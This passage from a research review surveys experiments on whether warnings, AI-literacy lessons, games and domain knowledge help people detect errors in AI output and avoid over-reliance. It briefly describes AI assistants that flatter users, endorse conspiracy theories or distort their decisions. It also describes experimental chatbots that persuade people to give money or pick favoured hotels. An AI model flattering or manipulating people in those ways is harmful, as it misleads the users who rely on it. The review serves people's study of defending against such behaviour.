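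The task also made it unusually easy for a warning to work. People working alone classified 96% of the critical images correctly, so a warned person only had to look at the image and rely on their own judgement. Someone without legal training who doubts an AI summary of a lease can't check it as easily.

### Warnings next to chatbot answers

An early study of chatbot text also had an encouraging result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Six answers were genuine, six contained minor hallucinations and six contained major ones. The researchers had prompted the model to make things up. For example, one answer changed the colour white to a "pale violet hue" in the minor version and to a brilliant neon green in the major one. About half of the participants saw a tag on every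 answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), the warning tag lowered the average rating of minor hallucinations from 3.29 to 3.13 and of major ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of genuine answers stayed at about 4.0. The share of hallucinations that people rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32% for minor ones and from 48% to 57% for major ones. The warning made people better at telling genuine answers from hallucinations, but they still missed about two thirds of the minor ones. It did not make them less likely to "like" or share false answers.

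Two thirds of the answers were false, so a warning was more appropriate than it would be at work. Many of the fabrications were also odd enough for an attentive reader to notice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer on harder problems. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing GPT-4o advice that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad. For about 100 participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem.

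On the logic questions, the disclaimer seemed to help participants both reject wrong advice and follow right advice. When wrong advice conflicted with their first answer, participants resisted it in 56% of responses, compared with 44% without a disclaimer. When the advice was right, they followed it in 71% of responses, compared with 66%. Neither change was clearly significant alone, but the ratio between following right and wrong advice improved significantly (p = 0.04). This was one of many comparisons, and the share of correct final answers did not change significantly.

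In the bean estimates, the disclaimer's effect looked more like general caution. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as relying on it, people who saw the disclaimer resisted bad advice more often (47% against 39%) but also followed good advice less often (74% against 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could only prompt them to think again.

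When most AI output is sound, a small drop in people's accuracy on it can outweigh a larger gain on faulty output. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, a 2025 paper on warnings for AI question-answering, a standard warning raised the accuracy of people's answers from 64% to 81% when the AI's output contained a low level of hallucination. When the output contained none, accuracy fell from 100% to 97%. That drop may be due to chance, but if it is real and 30 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the warning would produce about 5 more correct answers on the faulty outputs and 29 fewer on the sound ones.

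*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice rather than warnings, illustrates the same problem with measured behaviour. The AI was right in 75% of the trials. People overrode 35% of its wrong recommendations with one interface design and 44% with another, but they also overrode more of its right ones, 23% with the first design and 32% with the second. Per 100 decisions, the more sceptical group corrected about two more AI errors and introduced about seven more of its own.

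### Less trust, but the same beliefs

A longer explanation of why AI makes mistakes can also fail to help people reject wrong answers. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested "source-focused inoculation", which attacks AI's credibility as a source. This is closer to a lesson than a bare warning is, but it does not train people to find errors.

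In the first experiment, 603 Americans read an article. Most read a one-sided argument, written with ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. One group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes produce false claims. Another group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article. Everyone then did a one-minute word puzzle and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the policy.

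The passage reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but the disclaimer had no detectable effect on that trust. Neither made people agree less with the article's conclusions. For each treatment, the data were almost six times as likely if it had no effect on agreement as if it had one.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a longer passage that described a specific type of failure, in which AI tools invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. The article then cited a non-existent Professor Michael Roberts for a 30% increase in innovation. Trust in AI fell again. Agreement with the article's conclusions fell by d = 0.25, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The data were only 1.4 times as likely if the passage had no effect as if it had one.

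This second result is inconclusive about whether the passage worked. An effect of 0.25 would be in line with Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, which puts the effect of brief explanations and reminders on the credibility of misinformation at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. A short correction after the article significantly reduced agreement with the statements (d = 0.36), but not significantly more than the passage did. People who got both agreed about as much as a control group that had never seen the misleading arguments.

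Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more sceptical but did not know enough economics to spot the flaws in the arguments. Readers may also have assumed that they would notice any falsehood. The outcome measure may also explain the result, since someone can distrust ChatGPT and still favour tax cuts. Because all the AI content that mattered was misleading, the study can't show whether the passage would also have made people reject accurate information.

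### Why the results differ

Some people already distrust AI advice so much that a warning can make little difference. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether a warning helps people tell right advice from wrong.

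*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle AI errors while trying to get something done. It focuses mainly on systems that organisations provide, such as customer service chatbots and workplace assistants, and includes no new experiment. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers, and that information about where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising.

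That verdict on warnings may be slightly too harsh. It relies heavily on the trial with medical students and the trickle-down experiments, and the review leaves out the simulated diagnoses and *Fakes of Varying Shades*, where warnings did better. But Blanchard and colleagues usefully distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can make someone doubt an answer, but they still have to check it, find the error and act on what they found.

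Most of the results make sense in these terms. Checking the tissue images took only a glance, and common sense was often enough to judge the neon green answer. The economics readers became more doubtful of AI, but they also needed knowledge that most of them lacked, or a reason to look up Professor Roberts. The medical students apparently had plenty of doubt already. This explanation is still a guess, because few researchers have measured the steps separately. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's table measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. A better experiment would give everyone the same AI errors, vary both the warning and how easy it is to open the source, and record who opens it.

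Making answers easy to check isn't enough either, because people often don't check them. A lawyer can look up a court case in a minute, yet a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Many of the people responsible had probably seen a disclaimer, though the database can't show how many other errors a warning prevented.

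### Does a warning still work days later?

None of these studies appears to have tested people on a later day. Vicente and Matute, Nahar and colleagues, Bo and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues all ran single sessions that typically took 8 to 16 minutes. The simulated diagnoses give limited evidence of how a warning's effect changes within a session. In the first experiment, students who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong stayed about equally cautious throughout, while those who had read no warning followed the AI more over time. But in the third experiment, the error rate rose during the AI-assisted phase even among people who had read the warning.

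A warning under every answer doesn't depend on memory as a course does. The greater danger is that people stop noticing it. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility and compare it to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded. About 70% of their participants used chatbots at least monthly, so many in the group shown no disclaimer had probably seen one before. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of one more reminder rather than the effect of first learning that AI makes mistakes.

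If an AI system is right 97% of the time, nearly every warning its reviewer sees would appear next to correct output. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, which might keep them noticeable. An employer could try this by using the record of errors reviewers have found to attach warnings only to the kinds of output that have often been wrong.

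## Do lessons and games about how AI fails make people better checkers?

A lesson can go beyond a warning by explaining why AI systems make mistakes, showing what the mistakes look like and letting people practise checking. Researchers have tested only a few such lessons, mostly on small groups of students and mostly within minutes of the teaching. The results depend heavily on how much work it takes to check an answer. Few of the researchers also counted how many right answers people rejected.

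### A short text that mostly added doubt

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a text about ChatGPT with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Everyone read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The trained group also read about how it predicts text, its main limitations and how to use it sensibly, and saw screenshots of real mistakes. On average, the trained group read for 4.3 minutes and the control group for 0.9 minutes.

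Straight afterwards, the pupils worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils decided whether to use GPT-4o's answer, and those who declined chose from four others. The test measured both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Trained pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). In the table, a rejection counts as a flag, and d' and c are calculated from the group averages.

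| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (17 pupils) | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | +0.51 |
| Trained (19 pupils) | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | +0.15 |

On these figures, the text made pupils more suspicious and roughly halved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the same changes occurred at a workplace where 30 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, checkers would catch about two more faults and reject 172 more sound outputs.

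With so few pupils, though, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the text's effect on how often pupils accepted wrong answers runs from a decrease of about 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the text may have reduced over-reliance considerably. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed careless readers from the trained group only, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

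A general aversion to ChatGPT fits the results quite well. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused one, because an aversion should have made pupils reject more wrong answers too. But pupils did reject more wrong answers, by 7 points, and the interval includes much larger increases.

The pupils also had trouble with the puzzles themselves. When they rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Pupils could have spotted some of ChatGPT's mistakes without solving the puzzles. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer. They may not have read the working or may have given up on following it.

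Taking more time did not clearly help either. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The text had no significant effect on how long they took.

Two earlier texts seem to have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which over-reliance fell after people read a short text explaining that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data. They also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may differ because people trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Another possible reason, at least for Chiang and Yin's result, is that people learned from their text when to be careful, whereas a pupil who has read that ChatGPT sometimes reasons badly still doesn't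 know which of eight puzzles it got wrong.

### Lessons with practice

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, studied a lesson that did teach when to be careful. In June 2025, 19 high-school students on a summer course in the United States took a 2.5-hour class on hallucinations. It covered the knowledge cutoff (the date a model's training data ends), why models invent plausible references, why they agree with users too readily, and how to check answers against other sources. Students also tried to work out several models' cutoffs themselves.

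Before and after the class, students did two tasks with a chatbot and any other tools they liked. One was to answer questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The other was to find ten links to support one side of a debate. Li and colleagues logged what students did in the chatbot window and asked them to describe what they did elsewhere.

Before the class, nine of the 19 students accepted at least one of the chatbot's answers to the questions about current events without checking it. Afterwards, only one did. The evidence that the class reduced the use of non-existent sources is weaker. The number of students who handed in at least one fell from seven to four, because four stopped doing so and one started. If the class had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen more than a third of the time.

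Students had understood the part of the lesson about references. Before the class, three could describe how a model's way of choosing words leads it to make things up, and afterwards 18 could. Three of the four who still submitted non-existent sources had checked their answers in the other task. They knew about the problem and how to check, but didn't check every link.

Li and colleagues think the main reason is effort. Typing a question about Beyoncé into a search engine takes no longer than typing it into a chatbot, so students could avoid the error without extra work. Checking ten links is tedious, and finding ten sources without AI is harder still. Several students said they used AI for this task because it was faster, even if some of the links were broken.

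Feedback may also have mattered. The class went over the answers to the first set of current-events questions, so students who had trusted the chatbot found out that they were wrong. One student later switched to Google and explained, "Last time, LLM lied to me". In the lesson on references, nobody told students which of their links were broken. If feedback made the difference, a teacher could easily add it to that lesson.

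The improvement on current events is probably smaller than it looks. The study had no control group, and students answered four questions before the class but only two afterwards, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. They also took the second test right after a lesson on that problem. Many assistants now search the web on their own, so a lesson on knowledge cutoffs is less useful than it was. Li and colleagues measured over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a student who distrusted every chatbot answer and looked everything up would have scored perfectly on these tasks.

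The chatbot's wording seemed to affect checking too. Students checked 3 of 16 answers to current-events questions when the chatbot expressed no doubt, and 6 of 10 when it mentioned its limits or suggested another source. The numbers are very small, but they fit Bo and colleagues' suggestion to show warnings selectively.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 116 pupils in a French school, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 were in a control group that did not. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. The test, two days later, used science problems that had not appeared in the practice.

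In the test, each pupil used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each of which came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out some of the information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer. Pupils did not know that some prompts were missing information.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
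| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large (d = 0.80). Workshop pupils also distinguished more sharply between good and poor chatbot answers when judging whether an answer was correct. This is the most encouraging result for a lesson so far, because pupils applied what they had practised to a new subject two days later.

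The evidence is more mixed on whether the workshop helped pupils tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues measured this with d', which was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed, rather than notice more of them. That would still be useful, since Li's students failed at the same step. But the comparison of follow-up questions covers only incomplete prompts, so it can't show whether pupils also asked more questions when they already had a good answer.

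The workshop did seem to make unnecessary doubt less harmful, because pupils who know what a prompt has to contain can replace a good one without getting a worse answer. Pupils without the training scored 4.3 points lower on their final answers when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it. After the workshop, replacing a complete prompt did not lower pupils' scores.

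There are reasons to be cautious about all these differences. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. Their analysis accounts for each pupil giving several answers, but not for classmates sharing teachers and perhaps resembling one another. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

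The workshop also did not cover everything a reviewer does. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, and most of their measures concern what pupils asked the chatbot. A reviewer often receives finished work and never sees the prompt. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent would be to ask what information the AI system had when it wrote a summary, and whether it had the whole lease.

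A self-report questionnaire at the end of a course is a poor way to find out whether it worked. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01). The Estonian pupils reported that they had learned a lot about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its right answers.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

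People can still be misled by bad advice after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

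Doctors whose advice contained no inserted errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice in half of the cases. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice did no harm in the other half of the cases, the loss in the affected cases would be about 28 points.

This is good evidence that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall from the same flawed advice, the course prevented half of the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give some in each group sound advice and others flawed advice.

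Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't isolate the effect of AI training either, because all 60 of its doctors had received it.

The trial with flawed advice also measured only what happened when doctors followed bad recommendations, not how often they ignored good ones. A course that taught doctors to ignore ChatGPT completely would have closed the gap between the groups and might have lowered both scores.

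People may not be able to tell from experience whether AI advice is helping them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who diagnosed cases before and after using AI. With AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so students noticed that it had changed their minds but did not reliably know whether the change was an improvement. People who can't tell whether AI has misled them need to be given the right answer before they can learn from a mistake.

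### Playing the AI

The nearest AI equivalent to *Bad News*, in which players produce misinformation, is a game called LLMimic. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how players spend about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training and producing its output.

The game has three stages. Players first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Next, they answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they compare two acceptable answers and pick the one that human raters would prefer. A score shows whether each choice makes them a better model, and short explanations introduce ideas such as hallucination. The game also covers persuasion, and at one point players generate messages that use credibility and logic to persuade someone to lose weight.

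Fan and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States to play LLMimic or watch a video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them. Immediately afterwards, each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular reason, and a third recommended hotels, favouring certain "featured" ones. Participants knew they would not lose real money.

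LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% across the three situations. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37% of players would be. The estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and its 95% interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

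Players became harder to persuade in general, including by the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation, but they also see signs of better judgement, such as players rating the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did. It is odd to count that rating in the game's favour, because the researchers' own analysis found that the hotel chatbot relied on biased information more than either of the others. One might expect people who had learned to recognise persuasion to trust it less.

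Among people who gave money, players gave more on average to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the game affected who agreed to pay, so the comparison is between different kinds of people as well as between treatments.

It is unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but that increase did not explain their resistance, and their trust in AI fell no more than the video group's did. More importantly for reviewers, Fan and colleagues did not ask anyone to find an error. Refusing to give a chatbot money is a different skill from noticing that it has left a condition out of a lease, and the experiment did not measure whether people relied too much or too little on AI-made work.

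Another game lets players cause the errors. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom game in which children aged 10 to 15 use props, clothes and backgrounds to fool an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. In one example, the program identifies an empty glass as an astronaut with high confidence, probably because all the astronaut pictures it had learned from contained a round glass visor. Players can view a heat map of what the program responds to and look through its training pictures for clues.

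This game has an advantage over many lessons because players find out what triggers a particular failure and see that a confident answer can be wrong. But Hilke and colleagues have not yet tested what children learn from it. The failures are also easy to recognise, since any child can see that a glass is not an astronaut, so the game does not give reviewers the practice they would need with errors that look right.

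Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, describe their online platform as a "digital vaccine". Visitors judge whether short news texts are real or fake and whether a person or a machine wrote them. The analysis covers 918 judgements by 154 people, about six each, with no control group. Loth and colleagues think people got better at recognising AI text as they went on, because their average score on a scale from "human" to "machine" fell early in the session. But a falling average shows only that people rated the texts as more human, not that they were right more often. Recognising AI text is also a different skill from spotting AI errors, since text written by AI can be accurate.

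### A proposal to inoculate people against AI

Komissarov (2026) proposes a more direct use of inoculation theory in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. The paper deals with "disempowerment", in which conversations with AI distort what people believe, value or do. For example, an assistant might agree with someone's conspiracy theory or write every message they send to their partner. The term comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand.

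Under this proposal, people would experience AI failures in a controlled setting instead of only hearing about them. Komissarov expects learners to start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when AI lets them down, and end up able to decide when to accept an answer, when to verify it and when to ask an expert. In this account, the disappointment provides the threat that inoculation theory requires. One student on Komissarov's programming course let AI design a whole application, which then failed during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards took over designing the structure, using AI only for individual functions.

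Nobody has tested whether this works. The course had 57 students and no control group, and Komissarov acknowledges the risk of having noticed mainly the cases that fit. Komissarov writes that a proper trial would randomly assign people to inoculation, ordinary instruction or no teaching, later observe how they use AI, and check whether practice with one kind of distortion protects against others. In one suggested treatment, players would construct flattering or misleading AI conversations in a game like *Bad News*.

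The theory behind the proposal is weaker than Komissarov suggests. Telling students that AI hallucinates is closer to forewarning, because it challenges their trust in AI. Komissarov instead compares it to giving people more reasons for what they already believe, which McGuire found to be a weak defence. Komissarov also relies on the idea that producing misleading content protects people better than receiving a lesson, but comparisons of games, videos and texts do not clearly support this.

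Still, it is worth testing the central claim that people who have been fooled by AI errors resist them better afterward than people who have only been warned about them.

### Letting people see the system fail

Psychologists tested much the same claim on industrial control systems long before chatbots. They worried especially about omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not raise an alarm, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation from the system.

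In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm. The others only learned that failures might occur.

Experiencing failures worked better than being told about them, but only for the kind of failure people had experienced. People who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. They were no more careful about the system's diagnoses and made about as many commission errors as the others. With only 24 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for diagnoses.

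Bahner and Manzey also helped run an experiment, published in 2008, on people who follow an automated system's wrong recommendations. Trainees who saw some of the system's rare failures during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

One failure can apparently outweigh a long period of reliable performance. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a reliable system before it failed, and found that failures affected them more strongly than good experiences did. This is consistent with the behaviour of the student who switched to Google after one bad experience with a chatbot.

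Such a strong reaction can also go too far. Puppart and Aru cite 2015 research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it was right. A trainer who counts only omission and commission errors would miss this avoidance, because both are forms of over-reliance.

According to an older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means removed entirely, the trial with doctors supports this. But training can be worthwhile without removing the bias, and Bahner and colleagues did reduce one type of error.

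If the same pattern holds for text written by AI, a reviewer who has been fooled by an invented reference will look up references but may still overlook a missing condition. Practice examples would then have to cover each AI failure type on the list, so the list's length would matter more. Li's results are weak evidence that protection is specific. Students became careful about current events but often not about links, but those two tasks also differed in effort and feedback.

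### Knowing the subject

The alternative to teaching people about AI is teaching them more about the work they are checking. Experts already have this knowledge, and it protects them somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

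| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference. An employer who looked only at ordinary days, when the AI is nearly always right, would see little reason to pay for an expert reviewer.

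Becoming a very experienced radiologist takes years, and most reviewers will never have that kind of expertise. An easier option is to give them the relevant knowledge while they check. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, tried this with 276 people who looked for defects in video game screenshots, such as missing textures, overlapping menus and objects passing through walls.

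Each person checked 40 screenshots, ten in each of four conditions: alone, with extra knowledge, with an analysis by GPT-4o, and with both. The extra knowledge consisted of the game's design documents and explanations of possible defects. Working alone, people found an average of 41.3% of what they should have found, compared with 43.8% with the knowledge, 62.7% with AI and 64.4% with both. The knowledge added little overall, and its effect without AI was not significant.

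The results were different when GPT-4o was wrong. The table shows the share of available points people earned for each type of mistake GPT-4o made. Some categories may overlap.

| GPT-4o's mistake | Alone | With AI | With AI and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 41.3% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Described the scene wrongly | 41.5% | 35.2% | 44.5% |
| Described the scene correctly but misjudged the defect | 37.0% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
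| Got both the description and the defect wrong | 30.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Missed a real defect | 34.8% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Reported a defect that was not there | 27.3% | 26.3% | 21.8% |

When GPT-4o missed a defect, people who followed it did worse than people working alone, and the extra knowledge eliminated that loss. When it got everything wrong, the knowledge nearly doubled their scores, but they still scored well below people without AI. When GPT-4o made none of these mistakes, people with the extra knowledge still benefited from its help. The Estonian pupils, by contrast, became less willing to accept right answers.

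When GPT-4o described the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, people still scored about 15 points higher than those working alone. Presumably they used the description as evidence and made up their own minds. An AI system that describes what it sees as well as stating its conclusion may therefore be easier to check, provided the description is accurate.

The extra information did not help people with defects the AI had invented. They scored 26.3% with the AI analysis alone and 21.8% when they also had the information. It also lowered scores on the same pictures when people had no AI analysis, from 27.3% to 21.5%. People who have just read about what can go wrong with a game may start to see defects in pictures that have none, much as viewers of the European election videos found manipulation techniques in neutral posts.

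These comparisons are only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether chance could explain the differences that knowledge made in these cases. Participants also completed the four conditions in a fixed order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They spent only about nine seconds on each screenshot, which left little time to use a design document. The researchers measured scores rather than how often people accepted or rejected each piece of advice, so the scores reflect over-reliance and under-reliance only indirectly.

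Besides information about the game, the "knowledge" included GPT-4o's explanations of possible defects, some of which GPT-4o had identified itself. Where it had invented a defect, its explanation may have repeated the mistake and made it more convincing. The design documents did not have this problem, but Zhang and colleagues never tested them separately. Until someone does, it would be sensible to give reviewers reference material that does not come from the system whose work they are checking.
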